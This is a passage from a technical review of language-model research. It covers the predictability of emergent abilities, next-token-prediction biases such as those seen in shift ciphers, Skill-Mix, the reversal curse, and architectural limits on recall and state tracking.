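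It also leaves open why a threshold exists. Michaud and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that networks learn language as many separate pieces, and that a network may be unable to do a task until it has learned all the pieces the task requires. In the same year, Arora and Goyal developed a related theory of how models combine skills.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

If exact match and multiple-choice accuracy were the only reasons scores were hard to predict, a continuous metric should make them predictable. A larger group that included everyone who wrote the 2023 paper investigated this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step in five model families and on 12 benchmarks.

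The calculation starts with the probability the model assigns to the correct option, out of everything it might write next. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share. The model gets the item right if that share is larger than any other option's. For each item, the researchers measured how closely each of these quantities followed training compute.

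On a benchmark of school science questions, the logarithm of the initial probability given to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of items. After that probability was divided by the total for the listed options, only 40 per cent of items had a correlation that high. Converting the resulting shares into Brier scores made little difference, but scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

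Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it gives all 0.6 to a single wrong option, it answers incorrectly. So a forecaster who knows exactly how the probability of the right answer will grow still can't say whether the model will get the item right. Averaging over many items doesn't solve this, because the effects of shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out.

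The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it can't recover the information lost in the division. A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump from a plot without making the score easy to predict, although the 2023 paper had treated these two effects as occurring together.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

All these studies compared models of different sizes, almost always with a single training run for each. The result of a run also depends on its seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The seed can matter a lot, as it did for the hundred BERTs that did equally well on MNLI but very differently on HANS. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between seeds could explain sudden abilities.

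Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, which required applying the procedure to longer numbers than any in training. They used 200 random seeds at each model size, and 250 for a similar counting task. On counting, they could pick out one seed for which accuracy jumped as the models grew and another for which it rose almost in a straight line, with the same data and settings.

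At many model sizes, the runs on addition fell into two clusters: runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and runs that had not. As the models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. But the share of runs that got more than 20 per cent of answers right mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs.

For example, suppose that 40 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 36 per cent chance of getting a failure followed by a success, and would probably conclude that the larger size had made the ability possible. There is also a 16 per cent chance of the reverse, in which the ability seems to disappear as the model grows. When Zhao and colleagues widened the networks on the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded,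 even though the successful runs kept improving.

One change in the addition experiment was abrupt. No run succeeded in the smallest networks, but a cluster of successful runs appeared at three layers (or, when the researchers varied width, at two attention heads per layer). Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs failed until the networks were larger still, so a researcher with one run per size would usually overestimate the minimum.

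They then checked whether exact match had created the two clusters. For each answer they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged these values over all the answers. This measure changes continuously as the model changes, but its values still formed two clusters.

### Pretrained models with a new top layer

Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so for language models Zhao and colleagues instead started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba with about half a billion parameters. They replaced the values in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time.

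| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | MMLU accuracy across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0 in most runs |
| 10% | One cluster near 0, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or above in all runs |

Guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy, so accuracy near zero means that the model did not produce an answer in the required form. Models from runs in the upper cluster had learned to answer in that form, and some had also recovered part of the original model's knowledge. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached the upper level on every run with the 10 per cent mixture.

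The two clusters in the 10 per cent mixture remained when the researchers measured loss on MMLU instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (*p* < 0.001). With the 5 per cent mixture, MMLU loss also separated groups of poor models whose accuracies were all near zero. But the distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so a developer who looked only at that loss could not have told that the models differed so much on MMLU.

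In a third experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that has learned the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in the training data fitted both the correct rule and the shortcut. With three layers, most runs got about 70 per cent of the test sentences right, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs got 100 per cent and some got 0. The larger networks were more consistent, but the seed still influenced which rule they learned.

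These results count against part of what each side believed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had expected jumps to disappear under a continuous metric, but here successes and failures still formed separate clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Wei and colleagues had treated the model size at which a jump appears in a plot as evidence of when the ability becomes available. The addition runs suggest that smaller models may also have been able to learn it, but were less likely to do so.

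It is uncertain how far this applies to leading models. The addition and grammar networks were tiny and trained on artificial data. The Qwen2.5 runs all started from the same pretrained network below the top layer, so they varied less than 80 complete training runs might have, and models don't usually have to recover from having a trained layer replaced. The MMLU clusters mainly separate models that can follow the answer format from models that can't, and following the format is a narrower skill than knowing the answers. Nobody has trained a frontier model from hundreds of seeds to see whether its abilities cluster the same way.

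### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Wei's challenge in 2023 was to predict exact success from something that improves smoothly, and researchers have since tried several approaches. A common one is to predict a large model's loss, then convert it into a benchmark score using the relationship between the two in smaller models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of this approach. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or got worse over at least part of the range.

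Small differences in method could change the pattern. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The groups had used some of the same training text, but the first had offered fewer answer choices. Switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code also reversed which of two training datasets seemed to produce the better model for a given loss.

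Other researchers have had more success predicting accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy can be predicted directly from training compute, without first predicting loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learns to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues, since a method can do well on most tasks and still miss the few where accuracy jumps. Comparisons between released models can also mislead, because training on the test task can make scores look more predictable, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

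The hardest case is the one Wei and colleagues described, in which every small model scores near zero and there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the benchmark easier until small models could do some of it. They gave a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence its choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help had much the same effect as extra scale. They could therefore describe both with a single S-shaped curve, in which accuracy depends on

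β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃

where *C* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and the β values come from fitting the curve to the small models' results. The curve also has a floor and a ceiling. To forecast how a large model will do on the original benchmark, one enters its compute and sets *H* to zero.

They tested this on GSM8K with models trained using at most 10²⁰ operations, none of which scored above 2 per cent without help. The forecast for a model with a thousand times as much compute was within 3 points of its score of 25.9 per cent. A standard scaling law, fitted to the same models' scores without help, gave a forecast 13 points too low. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a standard law fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted close to 100 per cent for the largest, which scored 12 per cent. The forecast using hints was off by 3 points.

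The GSM8K forecasts depended on averaging several training runs at most model sizes. With only the original run at each size, the mean error across nine forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. One would expect this if chance affects when a model learns a skill, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, although the models here were ordinary pretrained ones. The researchers had only one run of the largest model, so they can't say how much chance affected its score.

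Wei and colleagues were right that extrapolating from small models' scores can fail badly. Wei left open in 2023 whether smoother measurements could give better predictions, and the forecasts with hints show that they sometimes can. The metric argument still explains how scores can hide progress, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the metric the first thing to check in any claim of emergence. But the argument is not a complete explanation, since thresholds and clusters can remain when the metric changes.

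Forecasting with hints also requires a benchmark with worked solutions. It does not help predict any abilities a model may acquire that nobody has thought to test, which Wei and colleagues raised as another kind of unpredictability.

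## Tests predicted from how models are trained, 2023 to 2026

Forecasts from smaller models can estimate a model's score, but they don't explain why it does much worse on one task than on another that looks just as simple. In 2023 two groups looked for explanations in the pretraining objective, next-token prediction. One predicted which easy-looking tasks models would fail, and the other argued that models should become able to combine skills in new ways as they get better at prediction. Each theory led to a test. In the same year, other researchers noticed that models could not recall newly learned facts in reverse, and the search for an explanation came afterwards.

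### What next-word prediction makes hard

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) objected that many benchmarks come from tests of human ability, such as school exams, which can show where models resemble people but may miss weaknesses that people don't have. They proposed starting from the problem a system developed to solve, as biologists often do. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored seeds. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of internet text, and this training may still affect its answers when someone asks it to do arithmetic. Ku and colleagues class this as a computational-level analysis, which considers what problem a system solves but not how it solves it.

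McCoy and colleagues' prediction that likely answers are easier would explain the gap between counting 30 letters and counting 29. They also expected models to do better on tasks that appear often in internet text, and expected the probability of the input to have some effect, though a smaller one than the probability of the answer. All three predictions applied even to deterministic tasks, where the input allows only one right answer. Their argument for the effect of the answer's probability uses Bayes' rule:

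*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how likely the candidate is as text in general. If the input is a coded message, only one answer fits, so the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, but networks rarely learn exact zeros. Suppose the message decodes to a sentence ending in "a bridge of their owl", and the network gives "owl" a fit of 0.9 and "own" a fit of 0.1. If "own" is a hundred times more likely than "owl" in that position, the product for "own" is about eleven times larger. A network's answers can show the same bias even if it doesn't carry out this calculation.

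### Common and rare versions of a task

Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "Uvca jgtg". Anyone who can decode one by counting backwards can decode the other. But a shift of 13, called rot-13, is about 60 times more common in internet text than a shift of 2, because people often use it to hide spoilers in online forums.

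GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of ordinary sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, and 51 per cent with a shift of 13, known as rot-13. These are the three most common shifts. It scored below 3 per cent on all the others, including 2 per cent with a shift of 2. The difficulty of counting can't explain why it failed at 2 but succeeded at 1 and 3. Frequency explains only part of the pattern, because rot-13 is the most common shift and GPT-4 scored lower on it than on the other two common shifts. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from the web text they used to count the ciphers.

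They found similar gaps on other tasks.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a word from a list of words | Use the first letters | 76% | Use the second letters | 3% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

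The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no particular use. Sorting also tested the theory. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy at sorting numbers was 82 per cent in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order.

To test how the answer's probability affected accuracy, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less likely versions of each. For the first, they replaced some words with unlikely ones that still fitted the grammar. For the second, they shuffled the words of the first. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding rot-13 fell from 51 per cent on the original sentences to 13 per cent on the shuffled ones. The researchers also altered single words, as in the bridge example, and GPT-4 wrote the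 ordinary word more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which it had hardly learned, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The input's probability mattered less, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21 per cent for likely sentences and 11 per cent for unlikely ones.

GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 single-token words correctly, so it had the information it needed for these tasks. This counts against the objection that models may not know which letters a token contains because they read tokens.

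### Retests on reasoning models

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for models than others, and they left the effects of post-training for later work. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), they studied one such effect by repeating some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. On acronyms, o1 scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters. Scores this high could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On shift ciphers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the message was an unlikely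 sentence. On ciphers and acronyms, it used far more reasoning tokens for the rare version, even where its accuracy was almost the same.

The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely. McCoy and colleagues suggested that text generation may favour likely words at each step of the reasoning, or that o1 may tend to select lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. They concluded that the theory must take account of every kind of training a model receives.

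Several later studies with other aims are relevant to the theory. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six models a simple letter-counting task. The models got 80.3 per cent of answers right without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with it, and two Claude models made no mistakes either way. Tasks this easy can no longer show whether models do better on common answers than on rare ones.

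Ciphers have been slower to reach that point. A method for generating better instructions in *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved accuracy more on uncommon shifts than on common ones. It also helped some weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini on its low setting. In an informal trial for *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a Caesar cipher correctly, but its reasoning often cast doubt on the answer because the decoded text made no sense in English. A preference for likely text would produce such doubt. In *CipherBank* (2025), models often got names wrong when decoding two more complicated ciphers. These errors fit the theory because names are hard to guess from context, but the same models also made many reasoning errors.

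So at least one early reasoning model was still biased towards likely answers, though task frequency affected it much less than it had affected earlier models. Measuring either effect in the leading models of 2026 requires tasks on which they still make mistakes.

### Why combinations of skills should improve

*Embers of Autoregression* treats next-word prediction as a source of weaknesses. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) asked what a model gains as it gets better at it. They picture language as a collection of short texts, each requiring several skills. One example comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To answer the question "Who feared violence?", a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", understand "because" and know something about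 demonstrations. Arora and Goyal represent this as a graph that links each text to the skills it needs. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on comprehension questions like this one across all the texts linked to that skill. Its competence on a combination of skills is its success rate on texts that need all of them.

The theory then uses a scaling law, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

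loss = 1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The 1.61 is the uncertainty of language itself, since a writer can often continue a sentence in several reasonable ways. The other two terms are excess loss, which a better model could avoid. A model split evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has an excess loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on that question. Making *N* and *D* ten times larger roughly halves the total excess.

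Arora and Goyal assume that errors on comprehension questions fall as excess loss falls. Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of texts. If each text requires a random mixture of skills, theorems about random graphs limit how many skills can have much more than their share of the failures. Without that randomness, the failures might all involve the same few skills, and the low error rate would be little evidence about the rest.

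Now suppose a tenfold increase in scale cuts the failures to 5 per cent. If the texts are paired at random, at most 10 per cent of the pairs contain a failure. The theorem then guarantees at least the same competence on pairs of skills as it guaranteed on single skills before the increase. Another tenfold increase extends this to sets of four skills, and a third to sets of eight.

This result is important because of how many combinations are possible. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order, while a large training set has perhaps 10¹³ tokens. A model that is competent on most sets of eight must therefore handle many it never saw in training. This contradicts critics' view that models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns they have already seen.

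The conclusion depends heavily on the theory's assumptions. The theory takes the scaling law as given and assumes that texts mix skills at random. Real texts don't, although Arora and Goyal allow for separate groups of texts on subjects such as science or finance. The theory doesn't identify any of the skills. Its guarantees apply only to text like the training text, and a model may never learn some combinations of skills.

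### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They compiled 101 language skills that appear in Wikipedia, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing. For each item, a program draws *k* skills and one topic at random, and the model must write a text on the topic that shows all *k* skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. One item asked for a text about duelling with a metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who was as certain to win as an object is to fall, and who could lose only because of uneven ground.

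The 101 skills form 5,050 pairs but about 79 million sets of five, and each set can go with any of the 100 topics. Even a model that had memorised many examples would therefore be unlikely to have seen a given set of five with a given topic. Raising *k* also makes the test harder without anyone having to write new items.

A grading model awards one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within the length limit. Yu and colleagues used 100 combinations for most models and gave each model three attempts at every combination. The table shows how often the best attempt received full marks when GPT-4 was the grader. Yu and colleagues generally stopped testing a model once its score fell below 5 per cent.

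| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

On Skill-Mix, larger LLaMA-2 models score higher at combining two skills, as the theory would suggest. But these scores are only indirect evidence for the theory, because Skill-Mix tests writing and the theory is about comprehension.

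To find out whether GPT-4 was producing new combinations, the researchers removed 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4's score fell to 12 per cent with five skills and 8 per cent with six. They then estimated the largest share of combinations that the training text could contain:

share ≤ *p*ₛ^*k* × *p*ₜ × *L*

Here *p*ₛ is the average frequency of a skill (at most 0.0144), *p*ₜ is that of a topic (at most 0.0022) and *L* is the number of sentences (at most 50 billion). These maximum values give about 7 per cent for five skills and 0.1 per cent for six. GPT-4 succeeded more often than that, so some of its combinations must have been new.

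The evidence for five skills is weak. A follow-up paper by some of the same researchers put the share at 11 per cent for a training set of 2 trillion tokens, and noted that GPT-4 may have trained on more. The margin is much wider with six skills, but only about a third of random sets of six would contain none of the 17 common skills. If the researchers filtered their original 100 sets, the 8 per cent probably represents two or three successes. The formula also assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs.

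Grading is another weakness. When the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did the grading, its own score with two skills rose from 28 to 90 per cent. It also rated the smallest LLaMA-2 above a Mistral model, whereas GPT-4 had rated the Mistral model slightly higher. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found GPT-4 more reliable, but GPT-4 was also grading its own work. Human graders didn't settle the matter, because five language researchers disagreed with each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

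### Learning to combine skills from examples

The follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training on examples could give smaller models the ability they lacked. GPT-4 wrote 13,957 texts that each showed one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. Skills such as logic and theory of mind appeared only on their own, so the researchers could later test them in combination.

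After training on these texts, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 improved from 4 to 37 per cent on sets of three skills that it had never seen combined, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 8 to 49 per cent. Mistral's score on sets of four skills rose from 1 to 26 per cent, even though no training text had shown more than three.

Training on single skills alone raised LLaMA-2's success with one literary or rhetorical skill from 52 to 87 per cent but left its score on pairs of skills about the same. Most of the gain from the full training set therefore came from learning to combine skills. Zhao and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus grade the results, because GPT-4 might give higher scores to texts like its own. Claude's scores were higher overall but showed the same improvement.

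These results go beyond the theory, which covers only combinations no larger than those in the training texts. They also show that scaling isn't the only way to improve a model's ability to combine skills. The researchers didn't repeat the training with different random seeds because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much the gains vary between runs.

### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Two researchers working on another project unexpectedly found that language models often could not do this. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the test they then designed with colleagues to study this failure.

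"The Reversal Curse" used invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time", so that no model could have seen them before. Its training data for GPT-3 contained 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. It also included other facts in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that facts can be reversed.

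When the question followed the order of training, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time and the right description 50.0 per cent. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.1 and 0.0 per cent. Exact-match scoring might have hidden partial learning, so the researchers also measured the probability the models assigned to the correct name. At all four model sizes tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, it was no higher than the probability of a random name. Models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so the failure applied to facts they had learned in training.

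"The Reversal Curse" then tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. However, LLaMA models without such post-training showed the same pattern.

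Sensitivity to the probability of the answer can't explain this failure. "Tom Cruise" is much more common in ordinary text than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", so on that basis alone the reversed question should have been easier.

### Explanations and remedies

Berglund and colleagues' tentative explanation was that training on "A is B" makes a model better at predicting B after A but doesn't require it to predict A after B, so what it stores about B may not change. Other researchers soon found support for this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80 per cent on one set of reversed questions, while LLaMA got 0.

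Enormous training sets don't remove the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things occur very often and most occur rarely, so a rare fact may appear in only one order. They trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact in the reversed text, and the models did much better on questions that reversed the order of a fact.

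Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such remedies change inside a model. In one experiment they trained small transformers on invented facts, giving nearly every fact in both directions but leaving out the reverse of 200. A model with standard next-token training still got almost none of those 200 right, while a model trained to fill in hidden words got all of them right.

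This success depended on training the model to predict the first item of a fact from the second. When the researchers never hid the first item, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero. They also compared the model's internal activations for a fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a probe, a small classifier trained on these activations, found no distinctive link between them. The model seemed to have stored the fact twice, once for each direction. The probe could detect only linear relationships, so a nonlinear link is still possible.

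Ordinary next-token training therefore still produces the curse, although a model can avoid it for facts it reads in both orders. It is less clear whether other kinds of model avoid it. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in hidden words. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) presents them as less vulnerable, but *DiffER* (2026) treats the curse as a problem they still have.

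Of the three lines of work, the cipher tests could most easily have refuted a theory, because McCoy and colleagues had predicted which of two equally simple tasks would be harder. Skill-Mix could not have refuted Arora and Goyal's theory so easily, because the theory doesn't specify how large a model must be to combine five skills. A low score might only mean that the model was too small. Researchers had no theory of the reversal curse to test at first, but a score of almost exactly zero gave them a clear result to explain. They could then change one part of the training at a time and see whether the score changed.

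## Tests predicted from what an architecture can compute, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have also derived tests from the limits an architecture places on what a network can compute. Much of this work began because attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Developers wanted designs that needed less computation, and small tests that would show whether a design worked before they trained a large model. Some of these tests measured recall, the ability to look up something from earlier in the text, and others measured state tracking, the ability to keep track of something that changes.

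### Induction heads and recall

Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues argued that a model's ability to learn from its prompt depends largely on induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions Daphne Barrington and later repeats the name "Daphne". A head in one layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Barrington" shows that it followed "Daphne". At the second "Daphne", an induction head in a later layer matches the current token against these records and makes "Barrington" the likely next token. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, note that interpretability researchers have found this circuit in pretrained models of many sizes.

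A cheaper architecture presumably needs some way to do the same thing, so designers tested theirs on a task called associative recall. An item is a list of pairs followed by a query, such as

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 B

and the right answer is 3. Among the cheaper designs were gated convolutions. A convolution gives each position a weighted sum of the tokens before it, with weights that depend only on how far back each token is. Gating then multiplies the result, number by number, by a transformed copy of the input. Gated convolutions solved the recall task perfectly at most lengths, which suggested that they could replace attention.

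In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found that gated convolution models did worse than attention models on real text. They pretrained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and compared their perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. The best gated convolution models had perplexities up to 2.1 points higher than those of attention models.

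To find the source of the gap, they picked out tokens that a model could predict by recall. They counted any token that completed a two-token sequence already present in the same text, if the sequence was rare in the training data. These tokens made up only 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion. The rule misses looser kinds of recall, such as recognising a paraphrase, so the true share of the gap due to recall may be different.

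The existing recall test had therefore been too easy. It had one query per item, always in the same position, and usually fewer than 50 different tokens. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a test that has several queries:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The second A comes 10 tokens after the first A, the second B comes 16 tokens after the first B, and these distances differ from item to item. This is hard for a convolution because its weight for a given distance is the same in every item. Attention compares the tokens themselves, so the distance hardly matters. In the experiments, items were 64 to 512 tokens long. Attention solved all of them with vectors of 64 numbers, but gated convolutions got above 90 per cent only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the item had tokens.

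If recall explained the gap on real text, adding a little attention where recall happens should close it. The researchers tested this by adding attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution model. The table gives perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters.

| Design | All text | Recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Gated convolution only | 11.01 | 5.98 |
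| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| With attention at tokens that had occurred before | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| With attention at tokens the model learned to select | 9.59 | 2.61 |
| With attention at all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 |

Attention at repeated tokens closed nearly all of the gap, while attention at random tokens made performance worse. In models half this size, attention at random tokens helped, but much less than attention at repeated tokens. This is good evidence that recall was the missing ability. The last design in the table beat the pure transformer with 18 per cent less computation, which is a practical reason to build hybrids that use attention in only a few layers.

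### Why five cups are hard

State tracking needs a different kind of theory because its difficulty comes from the number of steps that must happen one after another. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps pairs of them.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
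| Swap places 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |

Cup A ends in place 5. If the first two swaps had happened in the opposite order, it would have ended in place 3, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to determine where the cup ends.

Applying 1,024 swaps one at a time to find the final order takes 1,024 steps. A faster method combines neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then combines neighbouring pairs of those, and so on until one remains. This takes ten rounds, because each round halves the number left, and doubling the list of swaps adds only one round. But a transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is.

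Computer scientists study this kind of limit with circuits, networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. These circuits can use threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of inputs are on. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the ten-round method, but each gate takes only a few inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC⁰ contains everything a transformer can compute in a single pass, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

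TC⁰ includes some state tracking. To tell whether a light is on after many flips of a switch, a circuit only has to determine whether the number of flips is odd. With three or four cups, the order of the swaps matters, but the problem still breaks into a fixed series of counting problems like this one. Five is the smallest number of cups for which no such breakdown exists. Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into one about rearranging five objects. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the five-cup problem, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal.

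Most specialists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls the separation of constant-depth from logarithmic-depth circuits a fundamental open problem. In November, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) still had to assume this separation. Even shallow threshold circuits are hard to analyse. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) describes circuits with only two layers of gates as a frontier of the field.

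AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory in 2026, but they did not settle this separation, so the limit on transformers still depends on an unproved assumption. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none is about this separation. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

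### State-space models and the changes that passed the test

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, were among the cheaper alternatives to attention. Like a recurrent network, they keep a state of fixed size and update it at each token:

*h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the vector for the current token, *h*ᵢ is the state after that token, and *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are matrices. Updating a state after each token looks well suited to following swaps, and many researchers expected it to give state-space models an advantage over transformers.

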